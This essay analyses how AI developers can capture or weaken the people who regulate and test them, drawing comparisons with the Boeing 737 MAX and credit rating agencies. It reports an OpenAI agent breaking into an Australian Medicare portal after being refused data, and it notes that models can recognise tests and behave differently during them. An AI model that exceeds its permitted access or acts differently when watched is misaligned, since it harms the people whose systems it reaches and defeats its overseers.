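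Anthropic's defence is that the bill put into legal language a framework the company had promoted openly since June, and that its policies were sensible ones for Congress to adopt. In June the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests and not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The October draft included independent tests, and its harm thresholds resembled those in California's legislation. Hashim also thinks the draft improved on FRONTIER in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

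After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text, that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If the offices did ask, their request is an example of the dependence on industry expertise that McCarty worries about.

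Hashim suggests another motive, that the executive branch had targeted Anthropic and the company wanted protection from it. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models only months earlier, so wanting a court to check the government is understandable. But the same check would protect a developer whose model really was dangerous, so the motive does not settle whether the clause serves the public.

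The draft is not law, so it is at most an attempt at capture. Its publication let critics object within days, and the company made some concessions. If it had stayed confidential, a legislator might have introduced the text as their own. An overseer should therefore ask who wrote the first version of a bill as well as who sponsored it.

A developer can also influence a bill by objecting to it. In October Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, and that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The sources were unnamed, and it is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

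### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI's proposal concerns what would trigger a rule. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, suggested that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

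Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next were p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N, then:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the loss, which ranks models in the same order.

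The measure is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number, has fallen fairly steadily as models have improved, and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed on the company's behalf that loss is useful for such forecasts, and published the company's own loss curve in response. But Kaplan had three objections to a limit based on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Developers can shift the number by reorganising training or reformatting the test. And a limit on pretraining might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

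oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures behind the first objection. The capability index is a score for overall ability, on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule requiring extra safeguards for any model with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the more capable of the two. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, so these figures are stronger evidence against a limit on loss alone than against the whole proposal.

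A simpler problem, which a minister can understand, is that the companies hold the test data. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Anthropic also uses its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly perplexity falls at the two companies but not the scores themselves. A legal limit based on these scores would depend on a test that each company designs and grades itself. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping its own secret collection of recent text and running the test itself.

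Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These numbers also come from inside the company, although Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to the data.

There is little evidence so far that each company favours the measure on which it does best. A common ceiling would bind the leading developers first and give their rivals time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to shut rivals out unless only the leaders could afford the safeguards needed to go beyond it. The proposal is also voluntary, and for now it serves to set the agenda. If legislators adopt perplexity because it has already been proposed, developers will have chosen the trigger before the public debate about the rule begins. A legislator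 can ask the proponents of any measure to list which past models it would have caught and which it would have missed.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union let developers influence a rule through a formal procedure. The AI Act imposes broad duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how providers can meet them. The AI Office organised the process, independent experts chaired the working groups that wrote the code, and nearly 1,000 participants commented. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

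Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, in addition to the general meetings. The AI Office justified this by saying that the providers would have to follow the code. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the workshops gave the largest companies privileged access, while other participants had only written comments and crowded online meetings.

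One change to the text shows how hard it is to interpret such a process. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider of the most advanced models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. Civil rights groups objected, and the change did reduce what providers had to do. But the Act defines systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and fairly weak models can also discriminate, so the drafters could have made the same change without any lobbying.

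The drafts show only that the text changed, so an overseer would also need the providers' comments on the second draft and the chairs' reasons for the third to tell these explanations apart. If no provider had asked for the change, the industry probably didn't cause it. If several had, and the chairs' explanation repeated their wording, the suspicion of industry influence would be stronger.

The companies' later behaviour doesn't fit a simple story of capture either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. If the code had been written to please the whole industry, all of them would presumably have signed it in full.

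### Weak rules or barriers to rivals?

Critics of developers' influence disagree about whether it leads to weaker rules or to rules that keep out competitors. Most of the specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to need protection, a reason that has become less convincing since early 2024. The other said that legal barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

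The opposing view goes back to Stigler, and Dickinson applies it to AI. A flat compliance cost is easier for a large company to bear. A licence costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20% from a rival that earns $100 million. The large developer would gain from supporting the licence if the reduced competition were worth more than $20 million a year to it. A former congressional staffer described a milder version to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does, so that it pays little extra while its competitors have to catch up.

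*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for such barriers in recent decades, and have more often exploited existing rules. It also predicts that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies will press an AI regulator for protection from AI. This is part of its case against a central government regulator, so it does not treat industry influence as harmless.

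Accusations of capture can be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who warn that regulation will entrench incumbents, since the warning also serves anyone who wants no regulation. They cite research on Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire industry.

Developers reply that legislators need their expertise and that they have supported rules that bind themselves. The first point is hard to deny, but legislators can use developers' expertise without accepting their drafts. On the second, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and it supported an AI safety bill in Massachusetts while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and suggested a requirement like one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Because developers disagree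 on many questions, an overseer should record each company's position instead of attributing a single position to the industry.

Each view predicts different behaviour, and most of it is visible to someone with no technical training.

| What to look at | If a company wants weak rules | If it wants to shut out rivals | If it mainly wants safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Seeks ones that cover itself | Opposes ones for smaller rivals | Accepts them only where the risk is low |
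| Duties beyond its current practice | Opposes them | Supports those that cost rivals more | Supports some that cost itself most |
| Enforcement | Wants narrow powers and slow procedures | Wants strict controls on entry | Accepts penalties that could fall on itself |
| Private comments | Weaker than its public statements | Harsher on rivals than its public statements | Match its public statements |

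Anthropic's record is mixed on these tests. When it endorsed SB 53, it praised the exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, which a company trying to shut out those competitors would have opposed. It also noted that it and other leading developers already published similar safety policies, so its support did not show that it was willing to accept many new burdens. Anthropic did give up some freedom, because the law makes those policies harder to abandon later, and it gave this as a reason for its support. The October draft points more towards weak rules, at least on enforcement.

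Comparing a company's full list of requests on a bill, including the ones that failed, with the final text would provide better evidence. Even if legislators accepted 30 of 40 requests, that would not prove capture, because many might have been corrections that every expert supported. Requests that legislators granted without giving a reason, despite opposition from independent specialists, are more useful evidence. To test the theory that a rule keeps out new competitors, an overseer would also want compliance costs by company size and the number of new entrants before and after the rule took effect.

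## How developers can shape public inspections and the inspectors

Good rules can still fail at inspection. Public testers of AI models mostly work by agreement with the developer, which owns the model, the computers that run it and most of the records. The developer can therefore weaken an inspection without breaking a law or offering anyone a job.

### One test, from access to publication

Suppose a government institute has 30 days to find out whether a new model would help an amateur break into computer networks. The developer decides which version the institute tests. Testing the public version with its safeguards on shows how well they hold, but if the model refuses every request, testers learn little about what it could do if somebody got past them. They can learn more from a version that doesn't refuse. The developer may also supply an early version and keep training it, in which case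 the test results describe a different version from the one people will use.

The agreement has to specify what the test covers. The test might include cyberattacks but leave out persuasion, or include the model that the company plans to sell but not a stronger one that its own staff use. Under the June executive order, the government asks developers for access before they release a model to outside partners, so the order does little about models that stay inside the company.

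A model's score also depends on its tools, such as software that lets it run programs and retry after a mistake. The developer's engineers may have spent months on these tools. If government testers have to build their own in a week, a low score may reflect the tools more than the model. The developer can also limit how many requests the testers make. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears once in 500 attempts on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in 300 attempts is:

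1 − (1 − 1/500)^300 ≈ 45%

With 3,000 attempts, the chance is 99.8%. A cap on requests could therefore make a dangerous model look safe, even if the developer introduced the cap only because its computers were busy.

The developer also sets the release date. If the final version arrives on day 20, the testers have ten days with the model that customers will use, and they will probably spend some of that time repeating earlier tests. Developers often change models late for ordinary engineering reasons, so one late delivery doesn't prove that the developer meant to limit testing.

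Suppose the model then completes 12 of 40 practice attacks. The developer might argue that real networks are harder to attack, or that a rival's model already performs equally well. Either argument may be right, but the developer has more specialists to argue its case than the government has to assess it. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme to recruit technologists, had taken on only ten people by early June, six months after its launch, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An institute is in a much stronger position if it sets its pass mark before the test than if it debates the mark once everyone knows which mark would delay the release.

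Before an inspection report is published, developers reasonably ask to check it for trade secrets and for details that would help attackers, but the same check gives them a chance to argue for removing an embarrassing result. By contrast, the US road safety agency runs its own crash tests on cars and shares the data with the public, according to ABC News. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, though there is no public evidence that a developer asked it to.

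### The confidential American framework

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House official did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too.

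Under the order behind the scheme, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. If a model never appears on the list, an outsider can't tell whether it was too weak to qualify or the agency set the standard too high.

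Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model on them, and a published list of successful attacks would help criminals. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation.

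The letter warns that a framework shared only with the largest developers could "enable regulatory capture". This is plausible because companies that know the requirements can prepare for and argue about them, while smaller rivals and Congress cannot. But the groups had no evidence that the companies had shaped the framework in their favour, and could hardly have found any because they had not seen it.

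The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres' agreements with the government restrict what other work they can do, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would protect inspections better from a developer's influence than from a government that wanted favourable findings.

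### Too much information or too little

The law professor Wendy Wagner coined the term "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) for one way of overwhelming an agency. An American agency that writes a rule must consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores a significant one. Comments can be any length, so a company with a large staff can gain by sending long and highly technical material. The agency spends its time answering, and groups with less money give up trying to follow the argument, which may leave the company as the only outsider still taking part.

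In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters looked for signs of such an imbalance in 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did, although the agency probably needed some of these contacts to learn how factories worked.

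Flooding an institute with documents would work differently in a voluntary AI test, because the institute has no duty to answer every comment, but it would still use up time. If a developer delivers 3,000 pages of test results and a specialist can check 20 pages an hour, reading them takes 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, which is most of a 30-day test. The developer might have sent everything out of caution, and an institute that complained about too many documents would look ungrateful.

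A developer can also withhold information from the regulator. It might report the average result of its safety tests and leave out the worst one, or answer each question accurately and volunteer nothing. Wagner's theory is mainly about regulators receiving too much information, but withholding is probably the bigger danger in AI because so few public bodies can demand a developer's records. A developer can also do both by submitting a very long report that omits the important result. Neither practice amounts to capture by itself.

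### Borrowed access, results and tools

A developer can withdraw its consent to testing by the British AI Security Institute. If the institute finds a modest but embarrassing flaw in a model and publishes the finding, it may lose access to next year's model, which could be far more dangerous. An honest official might therefore tone down the report for the sake of public safety. The usual ethics rules do not help here, because the official is neither taking a bribe nor seeking a job.

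Some evidence suggests that this fear is exaggerated. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, and developers still agree to its tests. But the finding applied to the whole industry, so no single company had much reason to retaliate. A harsh report on one developer just before a major release would be a better test of the institute's independence. The US government also has some leverage. It showed in June that it could use export controls to restrict a model, so a developer that refused a voluntary test might expect a harsher measure.

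Regulators also rely on developers' test results, which saves money, and a small agency could not repeat every test. But developers choose which tests to run long before anyone asks for the results, and an agency that checks only the calculations will not notice that a test was never run.

A newer kind of dependence arises when a regulator uses a commercial AI model to summarise documents, write test software or grade another model's answers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of its assistant for $1. At that price an agency has little reason to build its own. A developer whose service the regulator uses might also be able to learn what the regulator is looking for, unless the contract and the technical set-up prevent it.

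A model might also be a biased grader. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), asked language models to compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries higher than others, even where human judges considered them equal. Those models are old and summarising news is not a safety inspection, but a regulator would be unwise to let a company's model grade that company's other models without a second grader. The British institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, gives it control over how a test runs, but any automated grading still requires a model.

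### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia this year showed how much a government can depend on a developer for basic facts. In June, an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The last date below comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

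| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
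| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

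The government was slow too. Nobody read OpenAI's email for a day and a half, and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear the news for days. But the government could do nothing before 10 September, because it didn't know that anything had happened. Even then it needed OpenAI's help, because Services Australia could examine its own portal but OpenAI held the record of what the agent had been trying to do. In its email, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

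A reporting deadline like New York's or California's would have removed only part of the delay. Even if this breach had counted as a critical safety incident under those laws, the deadline would have started when OpenAI discovered it, and the company apparently didn't notice it for about the first 54 days. A pre-release test wouldn't have helped much either, because the agent was internal.

The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also recommended exploring secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies, and encouraging the companies to set up research and training in Australia to give the government more leverage over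 them. Secondments could teach officials a lot. But the investment could also give developers leverage over the government, since a minister who has just welcomed a company's new research centre may hesitate to penalise it.

Australia now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The country had no such regulator in June, so the Medicare case shows dependence and delay rather than regulatory capture. The case seems to have made tougher regulation more likely.

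### Identity, status and relationships

Staff exchanges also affect how officials think. James Kwak, in a chapter on the financial crisis in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, asked why regulators who expected no reward might still adopt the views of banks. He identified three mechanisms, which work best when a question is complicated and the evidence doesn't settle it:

- Identity. Officials are readier to accept a view from people they regard as members of their own group.
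- Status. They give more weight to people they consider more successful or cleverer.
- Relationships. They find it harder to rule against people they know and expect to meet again.

All three could operate in an AI institute. A government tester might think of herself first as an AI safety researcher, in the same profession as the developer's safety team. She may have learned her methods from the team's papers and shared a flat with one of its members. When the team assures her that an odd result was a software error, she may accept an explanation that she would have questioned from a stranger. She might be right to accept it, because she knows that the team is competent.

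Cultural influence can make officials lenient towards some companies but not others. If the tester admires the safety staff at one company and distrusts those at another, she may treat the two differently. Cultural influence could also make officials stricter than most voters would want, if they share the worries of safety researchers.

There is little direct evidence on how strong these pressures are. Kwak's theory of cultural capture explains why well-meaning regulators might have gone easy on banks before 2008, but many academics and investors who had no reason to please banks made similar mistakes. To identify cultural capture, an overseer would need to find that officials treated similar evidence differently depending on who supplied it, and that the developer had tried to cultivate them.

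### The revolving door in both directions

Specialists already move between developers and public AI bodies. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute that later became CAISI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British institute. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. None of these moves is evidence of favouritism, and under Kelly the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI on the same day.

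Public inspection bodies would be hard to staff without people who have worked for AI developers, and these people know where a developer might hide a problem. But they may also still have friends at their former company, own its shares or see problems as it does. In a 1979 study of votes at the US Federal Communications Commission, William Gormley found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to support the industry, though their political party mattered more.

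Frequent departures also weaken an agency. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chris Fall resigned from the American centre in July. Whatever the reason, a director who leaves that soon has little time to build up a testing programme or defend it from outside pressure.

Some of the best evidence that the prospect of a job makes officials more lenient comes from patent examiners, who, like AI testers, make technical judgements that few outsiders can check. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners also granted more patents to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were recruiting. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests they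 were of lower quality and makes it harder to argue that the firms simply had better inventions.

By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, suggests that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally fought harder if they were heading for private practice, as if to show off their skill. The study followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. It also found some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington. Amit Seru's research on bank regulators found more departures when enforcement was strict, which also fits the idea that employers pay for expertise.

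The difference may depend on who sees the work. An SEC lawyer argues against other lawyers in open court, where prospective employers can watch. A patent examiner works mostly alone, and the firm filing the application knows best how generous the examiner has been. If so, confidential AI testing is more like patent examination. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw and cannot talk about it gains no public reputation for toughness, while the developer knows which testers were easy to deal with. Publishing more test results, with the testers' names, would then make strictness better for their careers. Nobody has yet tested whether this holds for AI inspectors.

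### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, a regulator with a large staff and strong legal powers still missed a deadly flaw. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

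The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long allowed manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work, since it could not afford to check every component itself. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its employees acted for the FAA, and they stayed on Boeing's payroll and reported to Boeing's managers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

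Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA staff who took part in test flights knew about the change, but the group that decided on pilot training did not, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The inspector general found that the FAA's certification engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

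In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that Boeing never told the FAA about this result, although some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew. Notes from a 2013 meeting show Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training requirements.

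After the Indonesian crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did.

Investigators agreed that the FAA had known too little but differed on why. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency couldn't assess MCAS independently because it had limited involvement with the system and knew too little about it. Information about MCAS had reached different groups in fragments. The House committee's Democratic majority blamed concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It said FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. It also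 cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

An expert committee that reported to the Transportation Secretary in January 2020 viewed delegation more favourably. It considered the system effective and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who was tried.

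Much of the MCAS story is about deceiving the regulator, which is different from capturing it. The overruling of experts is better evidence of capture, particularly because the committee found more than one case. The industry's lobbying for more delegation, which Congress expanded weeks before the first crash, is also better evidence. But the FAA had an honest reason to delegate too, because it would have needed many more engineers to do the work itself.

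### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Boeing case is most comparable to AI in what the regulator didn't learn. A developer could describe a much more capable model as a routine update, just as Boeing described MCAS as an extension of an older system. It could also change a model after the government had tested it. Several teams of officials might each receive part of the evidence, with nobody responsible for putting it together. And a developer's safety staff, like Boeing's representatives, work for a company that wants to release its product on time.

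Most public AI testers don't have the legal powers that the FAA had over Boeing. No airline could fly the MAX without the FAA's approval, and the agency could have demanded the information it lacked. It could also have taken back the work it had handed over to Boeing. AI developers, by contrast, do most of the testing because governments never acquired the ability to do it, so a government would have to build that ability before it could take over.

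Aviation also has clearer standards and clearer failures. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and AI has no agreed equivalent. A crash is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, but a model could help someone commit a crime without anyone tracing the crime back to the model. Authorities can ground an aircraft type, but they cannot withdraw every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

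AI should in one respect be easier to inspect than aircraft, because a developer can make an exact copy of a model. A second team can then repeat a test on the same system for much less than a test flight costs. But some models, unlike aircraft, can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so the second team would learn more by varying the test than by repeating it exactly.

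## How private regulators and paid assessors can be captured

A government that is short of inspectors could license private companies to inspect developers and make the developers pay for it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out such a scheme, which the two first proposed in 2019. Gillian Hadfield teaches at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, a company that the scheme would regulate.

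### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark think governments face a bad choice. Legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough, but if they leave the job to industry standards bodies, private companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. A regulatory market splits the work differently:

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's system approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
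2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires each company to buy oversight from a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the company and penalises violations. It may build software for this, for example to sample a bank's transactions automatically.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set.

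Competition should encourage private regulators to invent better methods, since a regulator that achieves the outcome more cheaply will win customers. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark don't expect the approach to work everywhere.

The final step appeals to a minister without technical staff because checking results takes less expertise than checking methods. Checking results works for bank fraud, which happens every day and is easy to count, but the AI risks that worry governments most are rare. If a private regulator became lax and the yearly chance of a disaster rose from 1% to 5%, it would have a 77% chance of going five years without one, compared with 95% for a careful regulator. The government would therefore have to audit methods, or find some minor, frequent failure that rises and falls with the larger risk.

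Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary version. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball considers a central agency the greater danger, partly because professions that fear competition from AI would lobby it for protection. His view has some merit, because a captured agency affects every developer and user, whereas a government could close one bad private regulator and let the others carry on. But protection from lawsuits also gives developers more reason to seek a lenient certificate.

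In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) gives another reason to avoid a federal agency. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House, so a president who wanted good news about AI could fire a regulator who reported bad news.

A private regulator might resist pressure from politicians and worried professions but still give way to developers, because each developer chooses and pays its regulator. An official who goes easy on a company can only hope to be rewarded with a job there later, while a private regulator gets its reward every year as a legal fee. If it has five clients paying $20 million each, one offended client could cut its income by a fifth by leaving.

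### What would keep a private regulator vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to ask how a government should pay private regulators. In their model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company can take precautions, or it can skip them and work s times as fast, with a probability r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If nobody inspects them and the precautions cost little, the companies as a group do better by being careful when:

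(1 − r) × s < 1

But a careful company loses the race to a careless rival. Companies left to themselves therefore settle on being careful only when:

(1 − r) × s < 1/3

If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, companies as a group are better off taking precautions once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but they don't choose to until it exceeds 78%. Between those figures, they skip precautions and would all gain from a regulator that stopped them. The 33% threshold reflects only the companies' own losses and would be lower if it included harm to the public.

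In the model, a private regulator can invest in good testing, which gives it a decent chance of catching a careless company and slowing it down, or save the money and catch nobody. Companies see this choice before deciding how careful to be. The table below uses invented figures to compare three ways of paying the regulator. It assumes that good testing costs the regulator $1 million more per company than it earns in fees, that the government offers $3 million per company, and that companies are careful only if their regulator invests in good testing.

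| Payment from the government | Good regulator earns | Poor regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: $3 million whatever happens | $2 million | $3 million |
| Bounty: $3 million for catching a careless company | A loss of $1 million, because the company is careful and there is nothing to catch | $0 |
| Vigilant: $3 million unless the regulator missed careless behaviour | $2 million | $0 |

Only the vigilant payment makes good testing worthwhile for a private regulator. A regulator that deters companies from misbehaving never collects a bounty. Bounties still look efficient because the government pays only for results, and Bova and colleagues warn that governments could easily adopt them by mistake.

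The case against bounties depends on companies adjusting their level of care to their regulator. If companies were careless no matter who inspected them, and a good regulator caught 80% of them, a bounty would earn the good regulator an average of $1.4 million per company and a bad one nothing, so bounties would work.

The vigilant payment is more demanding because the government must find out what the regulator missed. If it discovers only one miss in four, a poor regulator earns $2.25 million on average, while a good one earns $2 million. For the good regulator to earn more in this example, the government has to discover more than a third of the misses. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need a strong capacity to monitor the AI market. The overseer lacks the expertise for this, although faults are easier to find after release, when users and rivals have had months with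 a model.

Bova and colleagues also found that a regulatory market balances safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does, but this comparison is little help in understanding capture. The model matches each company with a regulator, so no company can leave for a more lenient one, and it has no term for anything a company might offer its regulator. It also simulates 50 companies and 50 regulators that copy their highest-earning peers, whereas half a dozen frontier developers would be more likely to bargain.

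### Competition among credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, have long been chosen and paid by the borrowers they rate. Until the early 1970s they sold their ratings to investors. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors. Once it charged issuers too, the difference disappeared.

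More competition doesn't seem to have helped. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed this in 2015, arguing that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. When they allowed for those differences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The harm from competition is therefore uncertain, but neither study suggests that a third agency paid by issuers made the other two more careful.

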